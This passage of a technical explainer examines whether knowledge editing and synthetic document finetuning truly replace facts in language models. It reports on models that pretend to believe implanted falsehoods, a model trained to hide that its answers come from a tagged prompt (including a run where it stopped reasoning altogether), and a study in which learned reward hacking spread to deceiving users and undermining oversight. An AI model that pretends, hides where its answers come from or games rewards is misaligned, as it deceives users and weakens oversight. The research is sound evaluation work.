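The tester can then tell the model that its training was wrong. Slocum and colleagues used a system prompt stating that the model had just been fine-tuned on something false and should use common sense and first principles to answer "according to what you actually believe, not what you were taught". They then asked the same open questions as before. The prompted models' scores fell substantially, while the SDF models' scores fell only slightly, except on some of the egregious facts, where SDF struggled. AlphaEdit did poorly both with and without this pressure.

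This instruction can work only if the model can tell which of its answers came from fine-tuning. A model might store both 1948 and 1949 but be unable to identify 1949 as the planted one. The researchers told SDF models that they had recently been fine-tuned on false information and asked what it was. Models whose training had included the document tag and ordinary web text could almost never name it. An SDF model that keeps its new answer under this instruction may therefore have lost the original, or it may still have the original but be unable to identify the new answer as the planted one.

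Asking a model to reason from first principles also gives stronger evidence for some facts than for others. A model can work out from general baking knowledge that 450°F is too hot for a cake, so a return to 350°F doesn't show that the original answer survived. It can't work out the year the WHO was founded, so a return to 1948 would be much better evidence of suppression, but the instruction gives the model almost no help in recalling the date.

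Slocum and colleagues also tested whether knowing about the technique would make a model more suspicious. They fine-tuned one set of models on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post describing SDF before implanting the facts, and for another set they put the post in the system prompt at test time. Neither lowered the scores. Oddly, adding the system prompt that argued for a false fact to a model SDF had already trained on that fact significantly lowered scores on egregious facts. Perhaps stating the claim bluntly makes a model check it when an ordinary question doesn't.

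### Critique and debate

In another test, the model reads a passage that assumes the new answer and has to identify what is false in it. A model that only goes along with the new answer in conversation may still identify it as the mistake. SDF models typically missed the planted falsehood, except when the new facts were among the least plausible. One model trained on an inverse cube law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but correctly called it false when asked to critique a text that asserted it. If the model had been tested only on physics problems, the edit would have appeared to work.

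Asking a model to find an error implies that there is one, so the model may name a claim simply because it has to name something. A tester can measure how often this happens by asking the same question about a passage on a fact nobody has edited. If the model calls 1949 false in 40 percent of passages about the WHO and 1946 false in 35 percent of passages about UNICEF, the wording of the request accounts for almost all of the first figure.

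Slocum and colleagues had Claude 4 Sonnet debate the models for four turns, arguing against the implanted fact and pointing out the contradictions it leads to. Prompted models often gave up the false fact. SDF models mostly kept it, and often tried to persuade Claude that Claude was wrong, citing supporting details from the invented story. They can do this because SDF trains a model on arguments for the new answer as well as the answer itself. A single-sentence edit to the WHO's founding year would give the model no supporting details to cite.

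A concession is harder to interpret. If the opponent says that bakers use 350°F and the model agrees, the original answer may still be stored, or the model may just tend to agree with confident speakers. Two more debates would help to distinguish these explanations. In the first, the opponent argues just as hard for 400°F, which was neither the original nor the new answer. In the second, it argues against an unedited true fact that the model learned in pretraining. If the model gives way in all three debates, it is easy to persuade, and its concession on 350°F isn't evidence about the edit.

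### Longer reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. More steps give a model more chances to notice that a planted fact conflicts with the rest of what it has learned. Slocum and colleagues used SDF to implant six facts in Qwen3-32B, two each from the egregious, subtle and before-cutoff classes, and varied the amount of reasoning in four ways:

- They prompted the model to think for 0, 2, 10 or 30 steps.
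- They asked for progressively deeper and more rigorous analysis.
- They asked it to think aloud for a simulated period, from five seconds to a full working day.
- They forced an exact number of reasoning tokens, cutting off longer reasoning and blocking the token that would end it early.

The prompt in every condition instructed the model to think critically about the reliability of its knowledge and possible contradictions. The amount of reasoning had a negligible effect on how often the final answer matched the implanted fact, both overall and within each class of fact. Longer reasoning also made little difference in the context comparison format.

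The model's reasoning gives more detail than its final answers. In one example about cakes, the model mentioned that 350°F is common advice, weighed it against 450°F and chose 450°F. The model rarely switched answers partway through, doing so in at most 10 percent of cases in any class. When it did, it usually moved towards the truth on egregious facts and towards the falsehood on more plausible ones.

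The mention of 350°F suggests that the model still had access to the original answer and classed it as a popular belief. That would be suppression by the definitions used here, even though the model passes the test. But the model could also have learned about 350°F from the synthetic documents, if they mentioned it as an outdated habit. A tester can check by searching the training documents for the original answer before running the experiment. *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (2026), by Sutradhar and Roger, describes an extra editing pass that removes any allusion to the true fact from generated documents, which would avoid this ambiguity.

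The researchers tested only up to 1,200 reasoning tokens, roughly a page and a half of text, because beyond that the model just repeated itself until it reached its length limit. They also suggest that developers don't yet train reasoning models to question their own factual beliefs, and that models trained to do so might behave differently. Qwen3-32B is a 2025 model, and reasoning models have improved a great deal since, so its persistence is weak evidence of how current models would behave.

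### Prompts that contain the original answer

In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) report the most striking figures for the return of original answers. They edited facts in Llama 3 8B Instruct and two Qwen2.5 models, then put one of three kinds of short text before the question. For the WHO, this prefix would be a short Wikipedia summary of the original answer (the year 1948), the original answer repeated several times, or a question such as "Was the World Health Organization founded in 1948?" They called an edit superficial if the model gave the new answer without the prefix and the original answer with it.

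The table gives results for Llama 3 8B Instruct on facts from CounterFact, a common editing dataset. The columns after efficacy give the percentage of cases in which the model returned to the original answer after each prefix. MEND trains a separate network to compute the weight changes for an edit.

| Method | Efficacy | Wikipedia summary | Repetition | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100 | 49.5 | 30.7 | 29.1 |
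| MEND | 98.3–100 | 35.2 | 34.5 | 33.7 |
| ROME | 100 | 55.0 | 61.7 | 38.4 |
| MEMIT | 100 | 52.8 | 40.2 | 37.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 100 | 72.5 | 68.2 | 34.5 |

AlphaEdit gets a perfect efficacy score, yet the original answer returns in 72.5 percent of cases when a Wikipedia summary precedes the prompt. Across all three models, two datasets and three prefixes, this rate ranges from 23.1 to 72.6 percent. Two features of the experiment make these results much weaker evidence that AlphaEdit mostly suppresses facts than they appear to be.

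The first is selection. Xie and colleagues took facts that the unedited model answered correctly, edited each with ROME, applied the prefixes, and kept only the cases in which the original answer came back. They did the same with MEMIT and MEND and pooled the results. The 72.5 percent is therefore a rate among cases chosen because they had already reverted after an edit by at least one of these three methods.

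Suppose the researchers started with 1,000 facts and 100 survived this filter. If AlphaEdit then reverted on 72 of the 100, its rate over all 1,000 could be as low as 7.2 percent. It could also be much higher, because the 900 discarded cases might have reverted after AlphaEdit even though they didn't after the other methods. The published rates aren't enough to determine the overall rate. They do suggest that AlphaEdit has a real weakness here, since it reverted more often than ROME after a Wikipedia summary even though the researchers selected cases partly for ROME's failures and not for AlphaEdit's.

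The other problem is that every prefix contains the original answer. Language models often repeat words from earlier in their input, so the model could be copying 1948 from the prompt. The repetition prefix is the clearest case because it mentions only the answer, not the subject or the relation. It still brought the original answer back in 68.2 percent of AlphaEdit cases, about twice the rate for the question, which names the subject. Copying would explain that pattern well. Xie and colleagues traced the reversals to particular attention heads in the later layers, but copying would also run through attention, so it would probably leave similar traces.

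The prefixes could also have weakened the edit without specifically reviving the original answer. Text before the subject slightly shifts the key that a ROME edit depends on, which could reduce the edit's effect. Consistent with this, Xie and colleagues found that the prefixes made the new answer less prominent at the subject's last token in the earlier layers, while the original answer gained little there.

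### The third-answer control

A prefix that names a third answer can separate these explanations. With the same edited model, the tester runs the experiment once with 1948 in the prefix and once with 1947, leaving everything else unchanged, and computes

advantage = R(1948 | prefix names 1948) − R(1947 | prefix names 1947)

where R is the share of attempts in which the model gives that year. If the original returns in 72 percent of attempts and 1947 appears in 70 percent, almost all of the apparent reversion comes from the prefix. If 1947 appears in only 20 percent, the remaining 52 points need another explanation, and the most likely one is that the weights still favour 1948.

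For the WHO, neighbouring years will do as third answers. If the original answer is a person or place, the tester should choose a third answer of the same type and similar fame, because a very common name may be easier to copy. The tester should also use several third answers, since any one may be unusual.

The tester can also run the control on an unedited fact. When the question follows "Was UNICEF founded in 1947?", the unedited model may sometimes answer 1947 instead of 1946. If it does so as often as the edited model returns to 1948, the new answer holds up against a misleading prefix about as well as pretrained knowledge does.

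The tester could avoid the copying problem by putting a Wikipedia summary of the WHO, with every date removed, in front of the question. The prefix might still weaken the edit, but the model couldn't copy 1948 from it. If the model then answered 1948 clearly more often than 1947 or 1950, that would be strong evidence of suppression.

### Models that pretend

A test can make a successful edit look like a failure, but questioning can also make a suppressed answer look like a replaced one. In a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, a researcher who replicated part of the SDF work showed how easily this happens. The false fact was that honey spoils. After SDF with 10,000 documents, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct scored moderately well on four measures of belief, two multiple-choice and two requiring written answers.

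The researcher then tried prompting the unedited model. When the system prompt simply stated the false fact, the model did poorly on three of the four measures. Adding ten examples in which a model answers in line with a blatantly false system prompt, such as one naming Alexis de Tocqueville as the first US president, raised its scores above the fine-tuned model's on all four. These examples seemed to work as an instruction to play along, so the researcher directly told the model to pretend that the fact was true. It then scored 100 percent on every measure, and at or near 100 percent under two further system prompts that earlier SDF work had used as stress tests.

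This model certainly held the original answer, so a model can score perfectly on all four measures even when that answer has only been suppressed. The researcher accepts that this matters less when a tester measures a model that nobody has tried to change. It matters more when someone keeps adjusting an editing technique until the scores rise, because this could select for techniques that teach the model to pretend.

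Slocum and colleagues also ran a pretence baseline and got a more reassuring result. They gave the model the false universe context and told it to pretend the context was true. It scored well on open questions and multiple choice, but poorly once they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning. They concluded that their SDF models, which held up under scrutiny, were not simply pretending. The two experiments used different facts and wording, and either difference could explain why pretence survived pressure in one but not the other. A tester therefore can't assume that a given pressure test will expose pretence, and needs to include a model known to be pretending in each new experiment.

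Training can also produce pretence. Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned models on conversations that supported a false fact, each with a system prompt stating that the fact was false and instructing the model to act as if it were true. When they removed the system prompt, the models no longer gave the false answer. With synthetic documents instead of conversations, the same approach weakened the effect but didn't prevent it for every fact. The researchers suggest that training on conversations changed only how the model plays a role. Removing the system prompt exposed the pretence in this case, but if a model had learned to pretend in every context, questioning alone might never reveal it.

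### Raising the stakes

The forum researcher tried to design a test that a pretending model would fail. Developers usually train chat models not to help people hurt themselves, so a model that only pretends to accept a false fact should stop pretending when acting on the fact would injure someone. A model that holds the fact as true would answer as if there were no danger. The new false fact was that bleach works as a sports drink. The researcher fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 10,000 documents for three passes and wrote questions from users who were about to drink undiluted bleach.

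The questions had to make the danger very plain, because the unedited model would go along with the false fact if the user's bleach was diluted or the plan to drink it wasn't explicit. The researcher expected the fine-tuned model to act on the falsehood and the prompted ones to refuse, but the results didn't match that expectation.

The fine-tuned model scored very low on both written measures, so it seems to have learned the bleach fact badly and might have refused because it hadn't learned the new answer at all. Another participant in the discussion suggested testing with a fact that is harmless by itself and dangerous only when combined with something else. For example, a tester could teach a model that uranium is lighter than air, then ask whether it is safe to jump off a building on a uranium surfboard.

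Models may also keep playing a role even when it leads to harm. The researcher later gave DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 a scenario labelled as fiction. R1 recognised in its reasoning that the setting was fictional and still produced harmful output. Conversely, a model might refuse to discuss drinking bleach because developers trained it to refuse such requests, whatever it has learned about bleach. Most overwritten facts can't be tested this way because errors about them, such as dating the WHO to 1949, are harmless.

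### New answers supplied in the prompt

Sutradhar and Roger produced a harder case of a model that holds one answer and gives another. SDF needs a separate training run for each set of facts, so they tried to train one model that would accept any fact placed inside a special tag in its system prompt. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on synthetic documents covering many false facts, each document preceded by its fact inside the tag. They then put a false fact that had not appeared in training inside the tag and questioned the model.

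A response counted as a success only if it acted on the fact and never mentioned the tag or the prompt as its source, in its answer or the reasoning before it. In one test, the original Qwen3-8B went along with a tagged fact in 30 percent of responses, but did so without citing the prompt in only 8 percent. On simple questions about unseen facts, the success rate rose from 9 percent for the original model to 65 percent after training on 100 facts and 86 percent after training on 10,000. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, followed the tagged fact about 90 percent of the time after training on 1,000 or 4,000 facts, but did so without citing the prompt at most 20 percent of the time.

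They also tested the models against push-back. The tester first asks whether a statement is accurate, then says that reliable sources contradict it, and finally claims to have checked authoritative references and demands a correction. A model passes if it asserts the false fact at the start and after both rebuttals. The original model passed in 0.6 percent of conversations and the trained model in 47 percent. Additional training that rewarded the model for using the fact without citing the prompt raised the pass rate to 55 percent. Models trained by ordinary SDF on the individual facts did better than both versions of the trained model.

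The trained model still held the original answers. At the learning rate the researchers chose, the model without the tag accepted the false facts no more often than before training. So a model that still holds 1948 could give 1949 as its own knowledge, invent supporting details, and keep to 1949 through two rebuttals in about half of all conversations. A tester who couldn't see the system prompt could easily conclude that the fact had been replaced.

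The extra training shows why a score becomes unreliable once developers train a model to raise it. The reward covered the whole response, including the reasoning, so the model might have learned not to mention the tag, as Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge. An early attempt gave credit for indirect references to the prompt. The model followed the false facts 95 percent of the time, but on direct questions, between 78 and 93 percent of the responses that followed them cited the prompt. In another attempt, at a higher learning rate, the model scored 100 percent but stopped reasoning almost completely, leaving almost no reasoning that could reveal where its answers came from.

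### What a pass and a failure establish

The same result can mean different things for different facts and prompts. The table sets out the main outcomes, using the two running examples.

| Result | What it supports | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| 1948 returns after a prompt that doesn't contain it, and more often than 1947 or 1950 | The original answer is suppressed | Very little, if the attempts are numerous and independent |
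| 1948 returns after a prompt that contains it | Nothing yet | Copying or deference, until the tester repeats the test with 1947 |
| 350°F returns after long reasoning about browning and drying | Weak evidence of suppression | General baking knowledge that a reference model would also have |
| A third answer appears | The new answer is fragile | Damage to everything the model stored about the subject |
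| The new answer persists through every test | Questions of this kind rarely bring back the original | Pretence, a hidden prompt, or a model that doesn't know which answer to doubt |

One well-controlled set of prompts is therefore enough to show suppression if it brings back 1948 far more often than neighbouring years, because a model that had lost the fact would be no more likely to produce 1948 than those years. Passing any number of these tests doesn't show replacement, because models that certainly held the original answer have passed them too.

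A pass still has some value because the tests can expose a shallow edit. AlphaEdit and plain prompting did badly under pressure that most SDF facts survived. A pass also puts an upper limit on how often users will see the original answer, provided that the tester's questions resemble theirs. It isn't strong evidence of anything more unless a pretending model has failed the same tests.

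## Testing whether related knowledge has changed with the fact

Someone could train a model to answer 1949 to every question about the WHO's founding, and to defend that year in an argument, without changing anything else the model has stored about the organisation. Facts learned in pretraining are better connected to related facts. For example, the pretraining data probably also mentioned the WHO's fiftieth anniversary in 1998, which is consistent with a founding in 1948. If 1949 has replaced 1948, the model should now date that anniversary to 1999.

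Tests of related knowledge use questions about things that follow from the fact, without mentioning the fact itself. They mostly measure how well the model has integrated the new fact, but they can also expose an original answer that direct questions miss. For example, a model that gives 1949 as the founding year but 1998 as the fiftieth anniversary has kept enough information for anyone to work out the original year, 1948, by subtraction.

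### Ripple effects

These tests go back to *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023), which defines the *ripple effect* of an edit as the set of other subject–relation–object triples that the model would have to add, change or delete to describe the world after the edit. The size of this set varies widely. Moving Rome from Italy to France changes the country of the Colosseum and the language people speak in Rome, while giving the musician Prince another sibling changes very little.

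The full set of related facts can be huge, so Cohen and colleagues tested only those within two steps of the edit's subject or object. They used six criteria, which the table applies to the WHO where possible.

| Criterion | What the model should do | Example after an edit to 1949 |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Update facts that follow by a rule | The fiftieth anniversary fell in 1999 |
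| Compositionality I | Combine the new answer with other facts about it | NATO dates from the same year as the WHO |
| Compositionality II | Reach the new answer through a different subject | The agency that led the eradication of smallpox dates from 1949 |
| Subject aliasing | Give the new answer under another name | "WHO" and the full name get the same year |
| Relation specificity | Keep unrelated facts about the subject | The headquarters are still in Geneva |
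| Preservation | Keep the other values of a relation that can have several | None for a founding year; Prince's existing siblings stay his siblings |

A question is useful only if the original fact and its replacement imply different answers. Harry Truman was US president in both 1948 and 1949, so asking who was president when the WHO began would not show which year the model is using.

The benchmark takes its facts from Wikidata, a public database. It has 2,000 recently added facts, 1,000 random ones and 1,000 about subjects with heavily viewed Wikipedia pages. Each edit comes with roughly 19 to 27 questions. Cohen and colleagues compared models edited with ROME, MEMIT and MEND to *in-context editing*, which leaves the weights unchanged and puts a sentence beginning "Imagine that" before the question.

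The three editing methods averaged between 38 and 66 percent. They scored at least 86.8 percent on other names for the subject in every setting, but much lower on the other categories. On GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 26.5 percent on logical generalization and about 38 percent on each kind of composition. *ChainEdit* (2025), a later attempt to make edits spread to related facts, describes logical generalization as the most challenging category. That was true for ROME and MEMIT on GPT-2 XL, but MEND scored 39.1 percent on logical generalization and only 17.0 and 13.6 percent on the two kinds of composition.

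Facts about well-known subjects were harder to change consistently. For ROME on GPT-J, logical generalization fell from 53.8 percent on random facts to 5.5 percent on facts about popular subjects. Cohen and colleagues suggest this is because popular subjects have more related facts to update. It may also matter that many of those related facts appeared directly in the training text. For example, a model doesn't need to calculate the year of the WHO's fiftieth anniversary if its training text often mentioned the celebrations in 1998.

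Cohen and colleagues also sorted 200 wrong answers for each combination of model and method by type of failure. With ROME, the model gave the original answer to the related question in 20.5 to 27 percent of failures. In another 31 to 45 percent it gave an answer like "unknown", and in the rest it gave a wrong object or unrelated text. Only the first type is a sign that the original answer survives. The others suggest that the edit damaged something or that the model couldn't do the reasoning. A single accuracy score doesn't distinguish between these types of failure.

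The researchers counted only edits that had worked on the direct question, and only related questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit. The second filter is sensible, because a model that never knew who Prince's mother was can't lose that knowledge. But the first makes methods hard to compare. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which ran 100 of the edits on models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right, between 18 and 99 edits passed the first filter, depending on the condition, so the averages describe different sets of facts. A method that succeeds only on easy edits could look better at spreading them to related facts than one that also succeeds on hard edits. Testers can avoid this by comparing methods only on facts that all of them changed.

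### Working outward from the cake temperature

To build such a test for the cake, the tester lists what would be different if 450°F were the normal baking temperature, then sorts these consequences by how many steps of reasoning separate them from the temperature. The questions should not mention the temperature, and the tester should decide in advance which answer to each is correct in reality and which would be correct if 450°F were normal.

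One step away from the overwritten fact, the tester might ask for code that controls a smart oven and check the cake preset. A step further, the tester might ask about safety rules in a commercial bakery kitchen. Further still, the tester might ask about the bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how long the ovens last, which depends on how hot they run.

Distant questions are harder to answer by repeating training documents, since documents about baking at 450°F are unlikely to contain a maintenance budget. But the answers also depend more on other assumptions. Suppose a chain has 100 ovens that cost $10,000 each, and that an oven lasts 12 years at 350°F and 9 years at 450°F. Replacing them costs about $83,000 a year at 350°F and $111,000 at 450°F. The model's guess at the price of an oven could easily be off by enough to hide that difference, so one total is almost no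 evidence of which temperature it assumed. The tester has to average many answers or read the model's working.

The question can also fail if the bakery makes bread, because its ovens already run at around 450°F and its budget might not change at all. The question should therefore specify a bakery that makes only cakes.

### The three generality tests

Slocum and colleagues used three such tests of knowledge related to the fact. In *downstream tasks*, the model does a realistic job, such as writing the oven code or building a web page with a recipe. *Causal implications* are questions about a direct consequence, such as the bakery's safety rules. *Fermi estimates* are rough calculations, such as the maintenance budget. Claude 4 Sonnet again judged the responses, and the scores again leave out ambiguous ones.

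On all three tests, prompted models and SDF models generally used the new answer, while models edited with AlphaEdit generally didn't. The egregious facts, including the cake temperature, were the exception in the downstream tasks. Some effects extended to surprisingly distant topics. For example, a model trained on the false law of gravity changed its estimates of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars.

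A plausible reason for AlphaEdit's failure is that each single-sentence claim it edits in needs a compact subject and object. A claim such as "the amendment passed by 52%–48%" is compact, but it doesn't identify the vote as the one on abortion in Kansas. AlphaEdit edits the activation at the subject's last token, which also carries information about the preceding words, so adding the context made that activation noisier. Editing in many more rewordings of each claim didn't consistently help.

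The researchers published example responses for one false fact, that traders unconsciously place orders at prices related to the Fibonacci sequence. When a user asked whether a finance degree should require courses in psychology and neuroscience, the SDF model and the prompted model both recommended them and cited the invented research. The AlphaEdit model gave general arguments on both sides.

The Fermi estimate is harder to interpret. The question was about the annual tuition revenue of graduate programmes that combine psychology and finance. The SDF model's estimate was $66 million, the prompted model's $23 million and the AlphaEdit model's $23.4 million. The prompted model had used the Fibonacci claim to explain why such programmes were growing, and the AlphaEdit model hadn't. Their totals were almost the same, so in this case the false fact was visible only in the reasoning.

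### When the neighbours don't move

An independent researcher tested related knowledge without asking the model to write anything. A linear probe scored each statement from 0 to 1 by how strongly the model's activations resembled those for true statements. The researcher used SDF to implant three egregious facts, including the bad baking advice, in Llama 3 models with 3 billion and 8 billion weights. For each fact, the probe scored 20 statements that the fact would make more likely, their negations, and 20 unrelated statements. For example, if astronomers discovered a new dwarf planet in 2024, schools would be more likely to have updated their science curricula in 2025.

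In the smaller model, the baking fact's score rose by 0.53 and the score for its consequences rose by 0.27. In the larger model, the fact's score rose by 0.38, but the score for its consequences fell by 0.02. The consequences' scores clearly changed in the larger model for only one of the three facts, that the results of calculations depend on where you are. So a model's activations can change to represent a statement as true while its representations of related statements stay about the same.

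There are three reasons for some caution about these numbers. SDF also made the probe worse at telling ordinary true statements from false ones. In the larger model, the average gap between their scores fell from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78, so some of the changes may come from a less reliable probe. In the smaller model, the probe scored the invented dwarf planet at 0.94 before any training on it, which suggests that the probe was partly responding to how plausible a statement sounded. The models were also much smaller than the 70-billion-weight model in the main experiments of Slocum and colleagues.

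### Combining the new answer with old knowledge

A model can fail these tests even if its original answer is gone, because using 1949 in a calculation requires combining the new answer with knowledge that hasn't changed. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) studies this ability on its own, with questions such as "If Paris were located in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?" To answer, the model has to set aside the fact that Paris is in France but keep the fact that the tower is in Paris.

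In one experiment, GPT-4o and GPT-5 answered yes-or-no questions about cause and effect, so guessing would give 50 percent. Each prompt included a premise. Accuracy was between 90 and 100 percent when the premise matched the model's existing knowledge, and between 60 and 75 percent when it added something new, such as that heavy rain makes a boy called Timmy eat vegetables. It fell to about 50 percent when the premise contradicted the model's knowledge. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 160 worked examples raised accuracy to about 90 percent for new premises but helped only slightly with contradictory ones.

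This seems to conflict with the good results that Cohen and colleagues got by putting the new fact in the prompt. But they had filtered out failed edits and questions that the model couldn't answer beforehand, which would raise their scores. Some of the premises that Yamin and colleagues used also leave room for disagreement about the correct answer. One tells the model that excessive rain makes deserts expand, then asks whether excessive rain helps cacti grow. A model that answers no may have ignored the premise, or it may have reasoned that rain is bad for cacti even if it expands deserts.

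The Paris question is also difficult because it doesn't mention Paris, so the model has to get from the tower to the city before it can apply the premise. This could be a particular problem for ROME, which ties an edit to the representation of one subject. An edit to "Paris" can affect a question about the Eiffel Tower only if the model produces a representation close enough to that one at the edited layer.

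Yamin and colleagues didn't change what a model had stored about the premise, so their results don't show whether any original answer survived. They do suggest a useful control, which is to put the new answer, 1949, in the unedited model's prompt and ask the same related questions before testing the edited model. If the unedited model can't combine 1949 with the rest of its knowledge, the same failure in the edited model is only weak evidence about the edit.

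### Effects on other behaviour and later training

A fact can also affect a model's choices, which are even further from the original statement than an estimate. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (ICML 2026) used SDF on documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. This shifted the models' sentiment on closely related questions, but not on loosely related ones or in downstream tasks. In a separate experiment, training on conversations that expressed liberal or conservative views did affect a downstream task, a test of gender bias.

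The first result appears to contradict Slocum and colleagues, whose SDF models did use implanted facts when doing tasks. The results may differ because the tests looked at different kinds of consequence. Code for an oven has to contain some temperature, so a model taught a new one has to choose between the old and the new, but learning that factory farming is cruel doesn't require a model to write a different menu. A reader could accept every fact in the documents and still give the same advice, so unchanged advice is weak evidence that the facts didn't take hold.

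Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested how an implanted idea affects what a model learns afterwards. They studied *reward hacking*, in which a model in reinforcement learning gets its reward by cheating, for example by ending a program before the tests can run. Models that learn to do this often start to misbehave in other ways, such as deceiving users or undermining oversight. Telling a model in its training prompts that the cheating is acceptable can prevent this wider misbehavior. Jose and Stastny wanted to know whether implanting the same idea before reinforcement learning would also prevent it.

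They trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on about 56,000 documents, or 200 million tokens, which presented reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws in tests. That is about ten times as many tokens as Slocum and colleagues used for each fact. The trained model expressed the idea more often than the original model in every test they ran, including direct questions, downstream tasks, causal implications and debates.

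They scored some of these tests more strictly than Slocum and colleagues had, by counting ambiguous responses in the total. This matters most for distant consequences, where a response may easily show no sign of either answer.

Next, they used reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, which the model could pass by cheating. Bad behaviour then spread more than in models that had never seen the documents, though it should not have spread if the implanted idea had worked as the prompt did. A combined misbehaviour score rose from 0.298 to 0.432 in the model that had seen the documents, and from 0.265 to 0.298 in the model that had not. These figures leave out one evaluation on which the documents had already raised the score sharply before reinforcement learning.

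Jose and Stastny then tried to add a connection the model didn't already have. They trained it on documents claiming that AI systems that cheat for reward also tend to judge actions by their outcomes. After the model learned to cheat, it gave more outcome-based answers to ethical questions. Learning to cheat had little effect on these answers in a model that hadn't been trained on the documents. They conclude that SDF at this scale can add connections that carry through later training, but can't reliably override connections from pretraining.

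This is important evidence that passing the generality tests doesn't prove replacement. But the connection the researchers tried to override, between cheating and bad character, is diffuse, and pretraining text may support it in many ways. A single temperature or date might be easier to displace. They also tested only one model and one training environment, and they acknowledge that dividing connections into new and existing ones is probably a simplification.

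A tester could run a much smaller version of this experiment on the cake. After the edit, the tester would fine-tune the model on documents saying that a fictional brand of oven bakes cakes at 25 degrees below the usual temperature, without stating any baking temperature, and then ask for the right setting on that oven. An answer of 425°F would mean that the model had combined the later training with the new answer, and 325°F would mean that it had used the original.

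### Consequences that the new answer doesn't settle

Tests of related knowledge assume that the tester knows what should follow from the new answer, but often several different conclusions could. Slocum and colleagues raise this problem for their false law of gravity, in which the force falls with the cube of distance instead of the square. It is unclear whether a model that has learned this law should also change the length of the year.

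If the force on each unit of a planet's mass is k/r³, a planet on a circular orbit of radius r takes

T = 2πr²/√k

to go around. The constant k can have any value, including one that makes the Earth's year exactly as long as it is now. So the false law alone doesn't determine the length of the year, and a model that still answers 365 days hasn't made a mistake.

The false law does determine how the years of different planets compare. Mars is about 1.52 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so under the false law its year would be 1.52², or about 2.3 Earth years. The real figure is 1.88. The tester can ask for this ratio without assuming a value for k. Even then, a model could give the measured 1.88 and attribute it to some other influence.

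The same problem arises with the WHO, whose first World Health Assembly met in 1948. A model that has learned that the WHO was founded in 1949 could move the assembly to 1949, or leave it in 1948 and call it a preparatory meeting. Both answers fit the new founding year, and a tester doesn't need to decide which is more rational. The simplest solution is to leave such questions out, or to settle them in the training documents, as Slocum and colleagues did by writing detailed descriptions of each false world. To identify these questions, a tester can give several people the new answer, ask them the related questions, and drop any on which they disagree.

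### Using the new answer while holding the original

In both main sets of experiments, some of the best results came from models with unchanged weights. In-context editing beat ROME on the ripple-effect benchmark by an average of 29 points in LLaMA, which has 7 billion weights, and by more than 10 points in the larger GPT-NeoX. In Slocum and colleagues' tests, prompted models used the false facts much as SDF models did, but often abandoned them under pressure. All of these models still held the original answers, so a model can use the new answer in code, advice and estimates while the original is only suppressed.

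Passing these tests is evidence that the model has integrated the new fact with related knowledge, but it can't show that the original answer has lost its advantage. A failure can show that the original still has an advantage, if the tester chooses the question well. Asking for the year of the WHO's fiftieth anniversary is a poor choice, because the model may have memorised 1998 separately and might return it even if it had lost the founding year, 1948. Returning 1998 would still be a trace of the original answer, but it wouldn't show that the model could use 1948 for anything else.

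It's better to ask for something that almost no text mentions, such as the year of the WHO's thirty-seventh anniversary, so that the model has to add 37 to a founding year. Starting from 1949 gives 1986, and starting from 1948 gives 1985. Because models sometimes make arithmetic mistakes, the tester should compare how often the model answers 1985 and 1987, which are equally far from 1986. If 1985 is clearly more common over many independent attempts, the model is probably still calculating from 1948.

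## Reading the model's internal activity for the old answer

Even if a model answers 1949 to every question, its activations may still contain traces of 1948. Someone with access to the weights can look for these traces by recording the activations while the model processes text about the WHO. The two usual tools are the linear truth probe, which classifies a whole statement as true or false, and the logit lens, which converts an intermediate hidden state into probabilities for the next token.

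### How a truth probe scores a pair of statements

To train a probe, the tester collects statements that have nothing to do with the overwritten fact, half of them true and half false, and runs the edited model over each. At one chosen layer, the tester records the hidden state h over the statement's last token, where attention has had the chance to gather information from all the earlier tokens. *Logistic regression*, a standard way to fit a yes-or-no classifier, then finds a direction w and a constant b for the score

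s = w·h + b, with P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

so that P(true) is close to 1 for the true statements and close to 0 for the false ones.

The tester then runs the model on "The World Health Organization dates from 1949" and on the same sentence with 1948. If the probe's scores are 2 and −1, the probabilities of being true are 0.88 and 0.27, so the probe classifies the new answer as true and the original as false.

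Slocum and colleagues trained their probe on 200 true and false statements from DBpedia14, a dataset that sorts things into 14 categories. Each statement was a multiple-choice question with an answer filled in, such as a description of a Colombian airline labelled as a company or as a plant. For each implanted fact, they made two statements from each of 40 multiple-choice questions, one ending with the new answer and one with the original. They counted a question in favour of the implant only if the probe classified the new answer as true and the original as false. A probe that classified statements at random would do this for a quarter of the questions.

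A hidden state contains thousands of numbers, so a probe has thousands of adjustable weights and can perfectly separate a few hundred statements even with shuffled labels. Its accuracy on the training statements is therefore uninformative. Trying every layer and reporting the best one creates a milder version of the same problem. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, avoid both problems by splitting the data twice. They set aside a tenth of the examples, choose a layer by five-fold cross-validation on the rest, train the probe at that layer, and then test it on the held-out tenth. They repeat this for each tenth, so every example gets a prediction from a probe that wasn't trained on it. Before training the probe, they also compress each hidden state to 16 numbers, which makes the probe less able to fit noise.

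### The standard probe

In their main probe experiment, Slocum and colleagues used layer 35 of Llama 3.3 70B. They first checked that the probe could separate true from false in other sets of simple statements, then applied it to the implanted facts. In SDF models, the probe mostly classified the new answers as true and the original answers as false, except for the most egregious facts, which include the cake temperature.

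Prompted models, which still hold the original answers, gave much the same result. A probe can therefore classify 1949 as true and 1948 as false in a model that has only suppressed 1948, so passing this test doesn't show that 1948 has been replaced.

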